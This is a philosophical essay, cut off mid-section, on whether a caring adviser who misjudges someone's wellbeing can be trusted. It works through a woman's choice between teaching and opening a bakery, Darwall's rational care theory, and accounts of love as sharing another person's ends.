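# Trusting an adviser who cares about you but misjudges what is good for you

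## The question, an example, and the basic terms

People take advice about their own lives from relatives, friends, doctors, paid consultants and, increasingly, AI assistants. An adviser who cares about someone will often steer her towards what is good for her, and most people assume that he will. But he can care wholeheartedly and still judge her interests badly. The practical question is whether such an adviser can be a trustworthy source of advice about her life. Philosophers have mostly worked on parts of this problem separately, in the theory of wellbeing, the ethics of care, the philosophy of trust and the study of testimony, but their work together bears on the question.

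Nadia is 34 and has a secure teaching post. She is thinking of resigning and putting her savings into a bakery, and she asks three people for advice. Her brother, who loves her, is sure that security is what matters for her and tells her to stay. A consultant reviews her plan and her circumstances. He is usually right about how such choices turn out for the people who make them, but he does not care what happens to Nadia once she has paid his bill. A friend tells her that the bakery is a wonderful idea, but he would also praise a decision to keep teaching.

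Nadia can ask of each adviser whether he cares for her, whether he wants what is good for her, and whether he knows what is good for her. Her brother cares for her, in the sense that what happens to her matters to him for her own sake, and he wants her life to go well. He is certain that he knows what would make it go well, but he may be wrong. The consultant knows what is good for her but does not care for her. Someone can also want a person's good without caring for her. If the consultant's firm paid him a bonus for every client whose life was going well five years later, he would sincerely want Nadia's life to go well, but only for as long as the firm offered the bonus.

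The friend is harder to classify. He may be fond of her, and he certainly wants her to enjoy the conversation, but he has never asked whether the bakery would be good for her. If he turns out to be right, it is by luck. Some philosophers connect the three questions more closely. Stephen Darwall, for example, defines a person's good as what one should want for her insofar as one cares for her. But a brother can care for her and still want the wrong thing, because what he wants may differ from what he should want.

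### What it is for something to be good for her

A person's wellbeing (also her welfare, her good or her interests) is how well her life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral value using the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good and good for its recipients, but that leaves open whether giving it is good for the giver. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) treats wealth as only a means, so Nadia's salary and savings are not in themselves part of her wellbeing.

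Philosophers call this kind of value prudential. The word can mislead, as Brown notes in *A Plea For Prudence*, because in ordinary speech prudence means caution. Nadia's brother confuses the two senses when he assumes that staying at the school is good for her because it is the cautious choice.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of wellbeing into three families, and most writers have kept his sorting. On hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, the bakery is the better choice if Nadia would enjoy her years there more than her years in the classroom, even with the four o'clock mornings and letters from the bank. On desire theories, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If she most wants a bakery of her own, that counts in its favour even if the work is less pleasant than teaching.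 On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities. Running a bakery might develop abilities that teaching doesn't use, but teaching also offers goods on such a list, so a list theorist needs a view about how to weigh them. The sorting is rough. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes the objective list as an "everything else bin" and points to theories that the scheme omits, such as those on which wellbeing is a person's own satisfaction with her life.

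Each family of theories has a well-known difficulty, and Nadia's case raises several of them. Hedonism implies that if a flattering friend convinces Nadia that customers love her bread, the false belief is worth as much to her as a true one, provided it feels as good. Robert Nozick imagined a more extreme case, a machine that would give a person whatever experiences she liked best for the rest of her life, without her knowing that none of it was real. Many people think it would be a mistake to plug in. The encyclopedia's entry warns against dismissing hedonism on that reaction alone, since the reaction may be unreliable.

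Desire theories need revising before they can help Nadia much. Parfit imagines a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but leaves the user with an intense desire for another dose every morning, which an endless free supply always satisfies. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, injecting someone with the drug would greatly benefit that person, which is hard to believe. Parfit therefore prefers versions that count only global preferences, meaning preferences about one's life, or a stretch of it, as a whole. On these versions, Nadia's wish to stay in bed on a dark morning does not count separately against what she wants from her working life.

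But she has never run a bakery, so her preferences may rest on ignorance. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which an orphan grows up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener. Desire theorists reply that what counts is what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician raises a problem for this reply. She knows every option open to her and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her. Others take the example as a reason to turn to objective list theories, which then face the charge of élitism because they imply that things people neither want nor enjoy can be good for them.

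### Advice, reliance, trust and deference

Prudential advice is a recommendation about what someone should do, supported by reasons that concern her own good. The definition goes back at least to the seventeenth century, when Thomas Hobbes distinguished counsel from command in *Leviathan*. "Do this" can be either, but a person who commands gives no reason beyond his own will, while a person who counsels argues that the action will benefit the hearer. Hobbes thought nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it.

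All three of Nadia's advisers give counsel in this sense, since Hobbes asks only that the adviser present her good as his reason, whatever he privately intends. His first condition for a good counsellor is only that the counsellor's interests not conflict with hers, so the indifferent consultant meets it. Hobbes is more suspicious of a brother who rings every evening to plead with her, because he took vehement urging as a sign that an adviser seeks his own benefit. That inference seems hasty, since the brother may plead because he is frightened for her, although even he would find it difficult to tell that fear from a wish to spare himself the worry.

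To rely on someone or something is to act on the expectation that it will perform. Nadia relies on both her oven and the consultant. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a long dispute over what else it requires. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, took trust to be reliance on the other person's goodwill, meaning his favourable concern for the one who trusts him. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, Nadia will be disappointed if the consultant's forecast fails, and may want her money back, but she would feel betrayed if she learned that her brother had hidden the offer of a cheap lease to keep her at the school.

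Trust is an attitude towards a person, and trustworthiness is the property of deserving it. Both usually concern a particular matter. Nadia can trust her brother to tell her the truth and keep her secrets without trusting his judgement of her career. Good intentions do not entitle him to act beyond what she has trusted him with. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if his motive is kind, he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter. Nadia's brother would be doing much the same if he rang the head teacher to say that she had changed her mind.

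Deference is accepting a conclusion because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. Nadia can take her brother's advice without deferring if he gives reasons and she finds them good, but she defers if she stays at the school simply because he is so sure. Covaci (2019) observes that deferring to a professor about physics seems fine, whereas deferring about the morality of capital punishment seems troubling. *Deference to Moral Testimony* notes that deferring about beauty provokes the same unease. Advice about one's own life mixes questions on which deference seems fine with questions on which it seems troubling. Nobody would think less of Nadia for taking the consultant's word on the price of flour, but they might if she took anyone's word on what makes her life worth living.

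### Five ways for her brother to be wrong

Here, a misjudgement is a false or badly weighted belief about what would serve a person's wellbeing. The brother's advice to stay could rest on any of five kinds of misjudgement, and more information would not correct all of them.

He may have the facts wrong. He may believe that a teacher who resigns can never get back in, and that Nadia would lose her flat if the bakery failed. If the school would rehire her and the lease puts only her savings at risk, two phone calls are enough to show him he is wrong. This is the only kind of error that information alone can fully correct, provided he listens.

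He may also forecast her feelings badly. He pictures the bakery closing within a year and Nadia in despair for the next five. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts, and they have mostly studied people forecasting their own feelings. According to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, people can usually tell whether an experience will be good or bad, but they overestimate how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last, including after career setbacks. This is a reason to expect less than five years of despair, though nobody can say how much less. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies in which people underestimated their feelings or predicted them accurately. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reports an argument by Levine and colleagues that much of the apparent error comes from how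 researchers ask their questions. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues also note in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (2026) that several studies concern specific and often rare events, such as election results. Feelings on an election night are a poor guide to feelings over years of working life. Learning what former bakers say about the year after they closed, and how Nadia took earlier setbacks, would still reduce the brother's error. It wouldn't eliminate it, because she may not react as they did, or as she did before.

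He can love her, and have known her all her life, and still misjudge what she values. Medical researchers have tested how well people predict what their relatives would want, because relatives often have to choose treatment for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. The systematic review *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Surrogates predicted the patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time. In Hahne and Carpenter's *Family Decision-Making in Serious Illness Scenarios* (2022), 68 adult children predicted their parents' preferences correctly 42.3% of the time and were poor judges of their own accuracy.

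Confidence was a somewhat better guide to accuracy in a larger survey. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over about their partners' end-of-life wishes. More than 80% believed they knew those wishes rather well or very well, and they answered more accurately than the rest. Still, the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On average, respondents gave their partner's exact answer for 5.1 of 11 preferences, but correctly judged whether 8.6 were important or unimportant to the partner. A brother who sees that security matters to Nadia, but overestimates how much, would fit this pattern.

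He may be assuming that she is as cautious as he is. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Differences in attitude to risk may explain some of their errors. Nadia can tell her brother what she values, but that may not correct his mistake. In the 2006 review, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were no more accurate. The comparison is limited, because those studies concern medical treatment and Nadia, unlike an incapacitated patient, can correct her brother whenever he gets her wrong. But he still has to believe her and not dismiss what she says as a passing mood.

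Even if Nadia and her brother agreed about her prospects, her feelings and her values, they might disagree about what wellbeing is. Her brother thinks a good life is a life free of worry, and that anything else Nadia wants or achieves is an optional extra. How far facts could settle the matter depends on the theory of wellbeing. Parfit points out that the versions of hedonism and desire theory he discusses are purely descriptive, so anyone who knew everything about what Nadia would prefer in each life would know which was better for her. An objective list theorist would also need to know what belongs on the list. Facts about Nadia cannot settle which theory is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing, that choice rests on reflective judgement, whichever theory one ends up with. Argument can improve such judgement, so asking her brother whether he would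 want Nadia to spend forty years pleasantly sedated might persuade him where a business plan would not. He deserves more patience here than over the lease, because philosophers have not settled the question either.

Finally, he may weigh the present against the future badly. Suppose he grants that Nadia would earn little and sleep poorly for three years, then very likely spend twenty doing work that suits her better. He still tells her to stay, because he gives the three years more weight than the twenty. He already has the facts, so more facts won't correct him, unless he discounts the later years only because he cannot picture them. In that case, it might help him to spend an afternoon with someone ten years into the trade. How much timing should matter is open to argument. Some philosophers hold that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines,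 even if both contain the same total wellbeing. On that view, the beginning is the right time for three hard years. The brother would need a reason for counting them so heavily, and so far he has told Nadia only that he is alarmed.

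## Caring for a person and wanting what is good for her

The brother's alarm is some evidence that he cares for Nadia, though it is a poor argument. People who care for someone are afraid when she is in danger and sad when she suffers, while a person who merely wanted her life to go well might feel neither. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) built his rational care theory of wellbeing on this difference between caring for a person and wanting her good. He argued that her good is best understood in terms of care. Critics have attacked the theory's definition of wellbeing, though some accept much of what he says about care.

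### The person and her good

Philosophers usually identify a desire by the state of affairs that would satisfy it. A gardener's desire for rain is satisfied if it rains, and a desire for Nadia's good is satisfied if her life goes well. Darwall argues that a desire rooted in care also has the person herself as its object. Nadia's brother wants her life to go well, and he wants this for her sake.

Someone who wants Nadia's good only as a means, like the consultant whose bonus depends on it, doesn't want it for her sake. But a person could even want her good as an end and still not care for her. Darwall borrows John Stuart Mill's account of the love of money to explain this. People first want money for what it buys, and the association grows so strong that they go on wanting it when they have no use for it. A consultant who has spent thirty years earning bonuses from thriving clients might likewise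 come to want their success as an end. After he retires, he reads that Nadia's bakery has won a prize, and he is pleased in the way a collector is pleased to complete a set. He wants her to succeed even though he gains nothing from it, but he doesn't care about Nadia herself.

A city official who wants residents to live well may be in the same position. If he wants only a high average, a stranger's good year fully makes up for Nadia's bad one, and he has nothing to regret. But impartial people need not think this way. Francis Hutcheson, who first wrote in English of the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers, based the principle on universal benevolence, which Darwall understands as equal care for everyone. An official who cared equally for everyone would give Nadia no special weight, but he would still be sorry, for her sake, about her bad year, whatever happened to the average.

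Two observations support the view that caring for someone and wanting what is good for her are different states. First, if the bakery fails, the wish alone explains why a person would be disappointed or frustrated, but not why he would be sad on Nadia's behalf. Second, we commonly say that he wants her to do well because he cares for her, but Darwall thinks we never explain someone's caring for a person by his wanting her good. "Never" may be too strong, since a tutor who is paid to get a pupil through an exam sometimes grows fond of the pupil. Even so, the fondness is something new, and the tutor could have wanted the pupil to pass just as much without it.

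In everyday English, "care" covers more than this. In Darwall's example, a man can care intensely about whether his shirts are ironed without any concern for the shirts. Nadia's flattering friend may care in that looser sense about keeping their conversations pleasant.

### Knowing one's own good and not wanting it

Darwall describes a depressed man who would rather stay at home and sleep than go out with friends. He knows that he might enjoy the evening and that going would be better for him, but he doesn't see why that matters, because he doesn't think he is worth caring for. A man who loathes himself may even treat the benefit as a reason to stay in. Darwall thinks both men are mistaken, but that neither contradicts himself.

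The example of the depressed man counts against a common account of wellbeing, on which calling something good for a person means that she has a reason to want it. On this account, he contradicts himself when he says that going out would be good for him but that he has no reason to do it. He would have to be confused about what his words mean, and he doesn't seem to be.

It also counts against equating a person's good with whatever she values. The depressed man still has preferences, and he prefers to sleep. People in good spirits can also put other things ahead of their own good. Some of what Darwall tries to provide for his children will benefit them, if at all, only long after his death, when he can gain little from anything. If a person's good were whatever she valued, nobody could knowingly sacrifice her own good for something she cared about more, except through weakness of will.

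An adviser can therefore consider the depressed man's evening in two ways. He can imagine how it looks to the man, which Darwall calls empathy, and then the evening will seem pointless. Or he can look at the man as someone who cares for him would, which is sympathy, and then the evening will seem worth having. Empathy is still useful, because it may show the adviser how much effort it would take the man to leave the house. But if the adviser relies on empathy alone, he will end up agreeing that the man should stay in bed.

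The depressed man knows what would be good for him but does not care about himself, whereas Nadia's brother cares about her but may not know what would be good for her.

### The definition, and the word "should"

Darwall holds that a person's good gives reasons to anyone who cares for her. This includes the person herself, but only if she cares for herself. He compares this with Immanuel Kant's principle that whoever aims at an end ought to take the necessary means. Someone who decides to catch the eight o'clock train commits herself to leaving the house in time. Similarly, in caring for Nadia, her brother commits himself to being guided by her good.

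A traveller can drop her commitment by deciding not to take the train, but the brother can't drop his merely by ceasing to care, because in caring for Nadia he accepts that she is worth caring for. If that is true, it remains true after he loses interest. The indifferent consultant then also has the same reason to want her life to go well, but doesn't respond to it.

So far, Nadia's good could be independent of care, and care could be a response to it. Darwall goes further and defines her good in terms of care. For something to be good for Nadia just is for it to be something that one should want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares for her. This defines the meaning of "good for her", so hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can all accept it and still disagree about which things one should want for her. In a review of *Welfare and Rational Care*, Dye points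 out that "insofar as" has to mean "provided that". If it meant "to the extent that", the bakery might seem to become better for Nadia as her brother grew fonder of her.

"Should" in this definition means that the desire is rational, or makes sense. The brother wants Nadia to stay at the school, but whether he should want this depends on what staying would be like for her and on what is worth having in a life. However much he loves her, he could be wrong about both. Two parents who love a child equally can want incompatible things for her, in which case at least one of them is mistaken.

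Care gives the brother a reason to find out what would be good for Nadia. It may also make him attentive, since Darwall counts dispositions to notice things as part of care. But if he is frightened, he may notice signs that bakeries fail and miss signs that his sister is bored. How anyone comes to know what is good for another person is a separate question, and he cannot answer it by consulting his feelings for her.

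### Two ways of wanting what is good for her

"He wants what is good for her" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters once someone tells him he is wrong about what is good for her. Suppose one diner orders whatever the chef recommends, and another orders the sole because he believes the chef recommends it. The waiter then tells them that the chef recommends the lamb today. The first diner has in effect already ordered the lamb, while the second has to decide whether he still wants the sole.

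Nadia's brother may want whatever is in fact good for her, or he may want particular things that he takes to be good for her, such as a salary and a pension. Philosophers call the first wish *de dicto*, because it attaches to the description "what is good for her", and the second *de re*, because it attaches to the things themselves.

Nadia's adviser may want whatever is good for her, or he may want her to keep her salary. As long as he believes that security is what is good for her, he will give the same advice in either case, so she cannot tell from the advice which he wants. The difference emerges when she shows him that the school would rehire her, that only her savings are at risk, and that she has been unhappy in the classroom for years. If he wants whatever is good for her and this evidence convinces him that the bakery would be better, he will have as much motive to help with it as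 he had to oppose it. If he wants her to keep her salary, he could admit that the bakery would be better for her and still hope that she stays. More probably, he would never admit it, because he would have a motive to reject the evidence and would look for a flaw in it.

Most people who care for someone have both specific wishes for her and an open-ended wish for whatever is good for her. A brother who had only the open-ended wish for Nadia would seem oddly remote. For correction, it matters whether the specific wish depends on the open-ended one. If he wants her to have a salary only because he thinks it serves her, the wish should fade when he stops thinking so. But a wish can outlast the reason for it, in the way Mill describes for money. A brother who has spent fifteen years wanting Nadia to be secure, at first because security would help her, may now want it regardless, and sincerely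 describe this as wanting what is good for her.

Nadia can ask her brother what would change his mind. He may say he would change it if he thought she would be happier, and then she knows what to show him. If nothing would change it, either he is very sure of his facts or he wants the salary for its own sake, and she can ask him which. She can also appeal to Darwall's account of care. Her brother says he wants her to stay for her sake, so by his own standard he ought to stop wanting it if staying isn't good for her.

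An adviser who wants whatever is good for a person may still not listen to her. He may be so certain of his own judgement that he never looks at her evidence, or he may assume that someone has talked her into her view. Wanting whatever is good for her gives him a reason to welcome correction, but he must also think he could be wrong.

Readiness to be corrected is not a sign of care either. The consultant with the bonus has a strong motive to find out what is actually good for Nadia and to change his advice when he learns more. He may be easier to correct than a brother who adores her but is fixated on the pension.

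### Whether Darwall can explain welfare by way of care

An obvious worry is that the definition is circular. If caring for Nadia means wanting what is good for her, then her good is whatever one should want for her insofar as one wants what is good for her. Darwall agrees that he can't define care in terms of welfare, but he says he doesn't need to define it at all. In his view, care is a natural psychological kind, a real state that people can identify without defining it. He calls it sympathetic concern and uses psychological research on empathy and sympathy to argue that normal human beings have a mechanism for it. Dye compares this strategy to the way people can refer to the water in rivers and lakes without knowing its chemistry.

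Dye nevertheless thinks the strategy is hopeless because it faces a dilemma. The connection between caring for someone and wanting her good is either necessary or contingent. If it is necessary, the account is circular again. If it is contingent, someone could care for Nadia and have no desire at all about how her life goes, but it is hard to imagine a brother who loved her and didn't mind whether she came to harm.

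The comparison with water may offer a reply, but the objection still has considerable force. Water necessarily contains hydrogen, although nobody could have learned that from the meaning of the word. Perhaps caring for someone likewise necessarily involves wanting her good, as a fact about the state rather than part of the definition. But people didn't need research to learn that those who care for someone want her to do well, as chemists did to learn that water contains hydrogen. That link therefore seems to be part of the ordinary idea of care.

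Another objection is that the definition gets the order of explanation backwards. If Nadia asked her brother why he should want the bakery for her, he might say "because it would be good for you". Under the definition, that answer means "because I should want it for you", which explains nothing. Darwall considers the objection by comparing welfare with truth. People should believe what is true, but defining truth as what people should believe would be a mistake. A critic can ask why defining welfare by what people should want is any different.

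Darwall's reply relies on how people can disagree about welfare. A novelist might happily believe that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people who care for him could agree about the sales, his feelings and every other fact of that kind, and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall argues that the only thing left for them to disagree about is whether one should want the illusion for the novelist's sake. By contrast, two people who agree that the book sold 12 copies cannot disagree about whether it is true that it sold 12 copies. Darwall concludes that welfare, unlike truth, is itself a normative concept, meaning one that concerns what people should do, want or feel.

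The example is better support for the claim that welfare is normative than for the definition. Two lawyers can agree on every fact about a trial and still disagree about whether the sentence was fair, so fairness is presumably normative too. Yet it seems right that a judge should want the fair sentence because it is fair. Welfare could work the same way.

A defender of the definition might answer that "because it would be good for you" is shorthand for the brother's real reasons, which would be that the work suits Nadia, that she would enjoy it and that she would have more say over her days. Once he has listed these, saying that the bakery would be good for her adds no further reason. This seems a fair reply, and it is a useful rule for advisers too, since a brother who can say only that staying would be good for Nadia has not yet given her a reason to stay.

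The rational care theory still has supporters. Brown (2025), in *How to Be a Prudential Expressivist*, adopts it as part of a broader view on which normative claims express practical attitudes rather than describe facts. One attraction is that it makes sense of very deep disagreements. A hedonist and an ascetic, who thinks the best life involves giving up pleasure, apply "good for her" by opposite criteria, yet they seem to disagree, rather than merely use the words differently. On this theory, they disagree about what to want for the people one cares for.

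Brown also quotes Peter Railton's observation that someone who earnestly told people what was for their own good, and was puzzled when they took this as a recommendation, would not fully understand what he was saying. This is easy to explain if claims about a person's good are already about what one should want for her.

Brown acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether talk of wellbeing is normative at all, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. Someone who believes that nobody ever has a reason to want anything could apparently still say that an operation would be good for Nadia, and add that this is no reason for anyone to want it. Darwall can account for the depressed man, because his definition concerns only what one should want insofar as one cares, but he has more difficulty accounting for someone who rejects every "should".

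Chris Heathwood has raised a different difficulty, based on people's bias towards the future, which he argues is rational. Suppose a patient wakes in hospital and cannot remember whether she has already had a painful ten-hour operation or still has a painful one-hour operation to come. She may reasonably hope that it was the ten-hour one, because then it is over. But ten hours of pain are worse for her than one, so what it is reasonable to want seems to differ from what is good for her. *Fitting Attitudes, Welfare, and Time* (2009) responds to Heathwood by attending to the tenses involved and to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value. The rational care theory may also be less vulnerable to this objection than it seems, since it concerns what others should want for the patient as well as what she should want for herself. If the patient were Nadia, her brother abroad might well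 hope that she had the one-hour operation, whichever day it fell on.

### What else people want for those they care for

The definition is correct only if everything one should want for a person, insofar as one cares for her, is part of her welfare. Parents want their children to be honest, and not only because honest people tend to prosper. Suppose the bank makes a mistake in Nadia's favour, and the bakery will close if she reports it. Her brother may, for her sake, want her to report it, because he doesn't want her to become someone who would keep quiet. If reporting it leaves her worse off overall, he wants something for her sake that is not, on balance, good for her.

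Darwall could answer that honesty is itself a large part of Nadia's good. Besides the definition, he defends a view, derived from Aristotle, that people benefit most from activities in which they appreciate things of real worth, such as listening with full attention to a moving piece of music or bringing up a child. He calls this a version of the claim that the best life for a person is one of virtuous activity. Nadia's honesty would then be a benefit to her, to be weighed against the loss of the shop.

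This answer has limits. Wolf (2006) observes in *Deconstructing Welfare* that Darwall presents the definition and the Aristotelian view about good lives as somewhat supportive of each other but logically independent. Someone could therefore accept the definition but reject the Aristotelian view, and so lack this answer. Darwall also cannot say that doing the right thing always benefits a person on balance, because he insists that people can sacrifice their own good for what they value. In some cases honesty will harm Nadia more than it benefits her, and Darwall would then have to say that her brother wants her to be honest out of some attitude other than care, such as moral concern.

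Many people who care for Nadia want her to decide about the bakery herself, even if she decides badly. Darwall attributes this wish to respect. Care and respect are both directed at the person, but someone who cares for her responds to her welfare, while someone who respects her responds to her dignity as a person who makes her own choices. A person may rightly think that a friend's habits are harming her health, and also think that respect counts against pressing her hard to change them.

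He illustrates the difference with a parent and a growing child. When a toddler refuses broccoli, the refusal may matter only as a sign that eating it will be unpleasant or frustrating for him. Once the child is a competent adult, what he wants matters in itself, and a parent who still attends only to the child's good is being paternalistic in the bad sense. By this standard, Nadia's brother goes wrong if he treats her wish for a bakery merely as a sign of this kind, even if he is right that the bakery would be bad for her.

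The distinction between care and respect is useful, but less convincing as a defence of the definition. If a brother watched over Nadia's welfare but was indifferent to whether she lived according to her own judgment, many people would say that he didn't care for her as he should, not that he cared for her perfectly and lacked something else. Some philosophers hold that loving a person partly consists in taking on her aims as one's own. On this view too, a brother who loved Nadia would want things for her that are not simply parts of her welfare.

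Raz (2004) raises a similar doubt in *The role of well-being*. He takes wellbeing to be the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. But he argues that it is misleading to describe caring about someone as caring about her wellbeing, and that wellbeing has a much more modest role in personal and ethical life. The bakery example suggests why someone might think so. Nadia gets up at four to make good bread, not to promote her wellbeing. Her brother could hope that the bread is good simply because she has set her heart on it, without first working out how much a good loaf adds to her wellbeing.

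Darwall can keep his definition by narrowing what he means by care, so that it no longer includes wanting Nadia to be honest or to make her own choices. But this makes the charge of circularity harder to answer. The more he excludes other concerns, the more care looks like concern only for her welfare, and the harder it is to say how someone could identify care without already having the idea of welfare.

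### Whether "welfare" means one thing

Darwall uses "good", "interest", "well-being" and "welfare" for a single idea, but Griffin (2006), in *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care*, is unsure that these words share one meaning. Rosati, in *Welfare and Rational Fit*, lists several things that "good for" can mean. Regular cleaning is good for Nadia's oven because it keeps the oven as bakers want it to be. A plan may be good for Nadia in the sense that it seems good from her point of view. Rosati sets out to explain a different sense, the one that concerns Nadia's welfare.

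According to Brown, Railton distinguishes a person's good from her wellbeing, and Shelly Kagan distinguishes her wellbeing from how well her life is going. Brown thinks such views are mistaken, but assumes this without arguing for it.

If Kagan is right, the example of the novelist gives Darwall less support. Of the two people who care for the novelist, one may say that he is doing well because he is cheerful and sleeps soundly, while the other may say that his life is going badly because he has devoted it to a book that almost nobody bought. They could both be right, since one is judging how he is doing and the other how his life is going. Darwall needs them to disagree about the same thing, and the example alone doesn't show that they do.

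Nadia and her brother may be talking past each other in the same way. When he says that staying is in her interests, he may be thinking of her income and her position at sixty. When she says that the bakery would be good for her, she may be thinking of whether she will look back on her working life as her own. They could settle part of their quarrel by asking each other what they mean, but they may still disagree about how much each of these things should count.

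### What is left if the definition fails

The difference between caring for Nadia and wanting her life to go well rests on how people feel and how they explain one another's wishes, not on Darwall's definition. A hedonist who thought that "good for her" meant "pleasant for her" could accept this difference. The bonus would still give the consultant no reason to be sad for her. Dye doubts that the definition succeeds but still credits Darwall with bringing out the conceptual connections between care and welfare, even if neither explains the other.

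In *Darwall on Rational Care*, Raz (2006) also accepts much of Darwall's view. He agrees that a life that is good for a person need not be the one she thinks is good for her, or one that satisfies her desires, even her considered ones. He agrees that people aim at what is worth doing, which differs from aiming at a good life for themselves and explains how they can knowingly sacrifice their own good. He also agrees that, insofar as a person's wellbeing is worth promoting, this is because people are valuable in themselves. This last point preserves the most persuasive part of the example of the depressed man, which is that his friends have a reason to coax him out for the evening because he matters, whatever he currently thinks of himself.

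Nadia's brother can care about her without knowing what is good for her, whether or not the rational care theory is true. If it is true, he can want something for her that he should not want. If her good is instead a fact that has nothing to do with care, such as how much pleasure her life contains, he can be mistaken about that fact. The two ways of wanting what is good for her are also both possible on any theory of what her good is.

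Without the definition, though, asking "What would someone who cared for her want for her?" can no longer settle what her good is, but it can still help an adviser. The depressed man might ask what he would want for a friend in his position and find that he would tell the friend to go out. Nadia's brother should use the question more cautiously. He already cares for her, so he is likely to answer it with what he wants himself, which is for her to stay at the school.

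## Care that shares a person's aims instead of promoting her welfare

Nadia's brother could instead ask what she is trying to do and help her do it. Some philosophers think this is a large part of loving her. They deny that love is mainly concern for the other person's welfare, which is how Darwall understands care. If they are right, the brother can be wrong about what is good for Nadia and still treat her well.

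These philosophers write about love more often than about care. In *Love First*, White illustrates the difference with an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Monique Wonderly. A teacher who learns that a student she cares about is gravely ill may say that she herself is fine but her student is sick. If her own child were gravely ill, she would not be fine. Nadia's brother loves her in this stronger sense, so the arguments apply to him, though they may not apply to everyone who cares about her.

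### Love with and without an aim

Their usual opponent is Harry Frankfurt, who thought love was above all a concern for the beloved's wellbeing for her own sake. The lover also identifies with her, feels that he cannot help caring, and would not accept a substitute. Someone eager to help the poor will help any poor person, but Nadia's brother would not be content to help some other teacher with her career.

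Frankfurt thought that love needs no reasons. Bagley, in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, repeats an objection by Troy Jollimore, who imagines a man with this same selfless, involuntary concern for a 1959 baseball card. If the man sees nothing in the card that makes it worth caring about, his concern seems to be a compulsion rather than love. The objection matters for advice because, on Frankfurt's account, the brother could be devoted to Nadia without having noticed anything about her.

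In *Love as a Moral Emotion*, Velleman (1999) thinks that accounts like Frankfurt's mistake what often accompanies love for love itself. People can dearly love a meddlesome aunt or a cranky grandfather whose company they can't bear. Love also doesn't always bring an urge to do the other person good. Velleman promotes his children's interests almost daily, but when he thinks of his brothers, friends and former teachers, he feels love without wanting to do anything in particular for them, though he would do them a favour if they asked. He thinks someone whose love was a bundle of urges to help and please would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare".

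Velleman thinks that love has an object but no aim. His example is a man who goes to a religious service for the sake of his dead mother. The son wants to do what she would have wished, much like a stranger who once gave her a seat on the bus because she evidently wanted to sit down. But the stranger need not have had any feelings about her. The son acts for her, and she is not a result he is trying to bring about. Velleman allows that acting for someone's sake may always involve wanting some result, but he thinks the attitude towards the person comes first and explains the wish. Darwall also makes the person the object of care, but he ties care to her welfare, and Velleman does not tie love to welfare in the same way.

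Velleman describes love as an awareness of another person's value that makes the lover drop his emotional defences. People protect themselves from others partly by not looking at them closely. Once a brother has dropped his guard, he sees when his sister is unhappy, and sympathy moves him to help. Love therefore often leads to kindness, but it can also lead to anger, and a teacher and student may express it by keeping their distance.

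On this account, only some of the brother's mistakes count against his love. If he thinks the school would never take Nadia back, he is just wrong about a fact. But if he has failed to see how unhappy she is in the classroom because seeing it would upset him, he is protecting himself from her, and Velleman thinks love stops people from doing that.

But seeing Nadia's value may not be enough to advise her. For Velleman, that value is her rational nature, which she shares with everyone. Nick Zangwill objects that love celebrates what is particular about a person. Bagley remarks that Velleman makes people special only in the sense in which preschool children are told they are special. Lord defends a related view on which a person's particular qualities do give reasons to love her. A brother who appreciated only that Nadia is a rational being would have no basis for advising her whether to choose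 a bakery or a classroom. Velleman can answer that a brother who has dropped his guard will also respond to everything else about her.

Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, object that people have needs as well as value. They draw on the Danish thinkers Søren Kierkegaard and K. E. Løgstrup. Løgstrup observed that whenever we deal with another person, we hold something of her life in our hands, even if only her mood that afternoon. Looking at Nadia attentively would then include seeing what she needs, and it would be odd for a brother who loved her to see this and not want her to have it.

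This seems right, and Velleman's examples don't rule it out. Most of the time he feels no urge to benefit his friends, but people want many things without feeling an urge. A man wants his house not to burn down even when he isn't thinking about it. Velleman's readiness to do his friends a favour suggests that he wants their good all along but rarely has occasion to act on it.

### The argument for sharing ends

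In *Against Beneficence* (2008), Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues that people who love each other should be less like benefactors and more like partners. She criticises what she calls the benefactor view, which holds that a lover is concerned with the beloved's wellbeing. Her alternative is the shared-ends view, which holds that someone who loves Nadia adopts her ends, meaning the things she has chosen to pursue, as his own. He also partly defers to her judgement about which ends are worth pursuing. White restates and defends the main argument.

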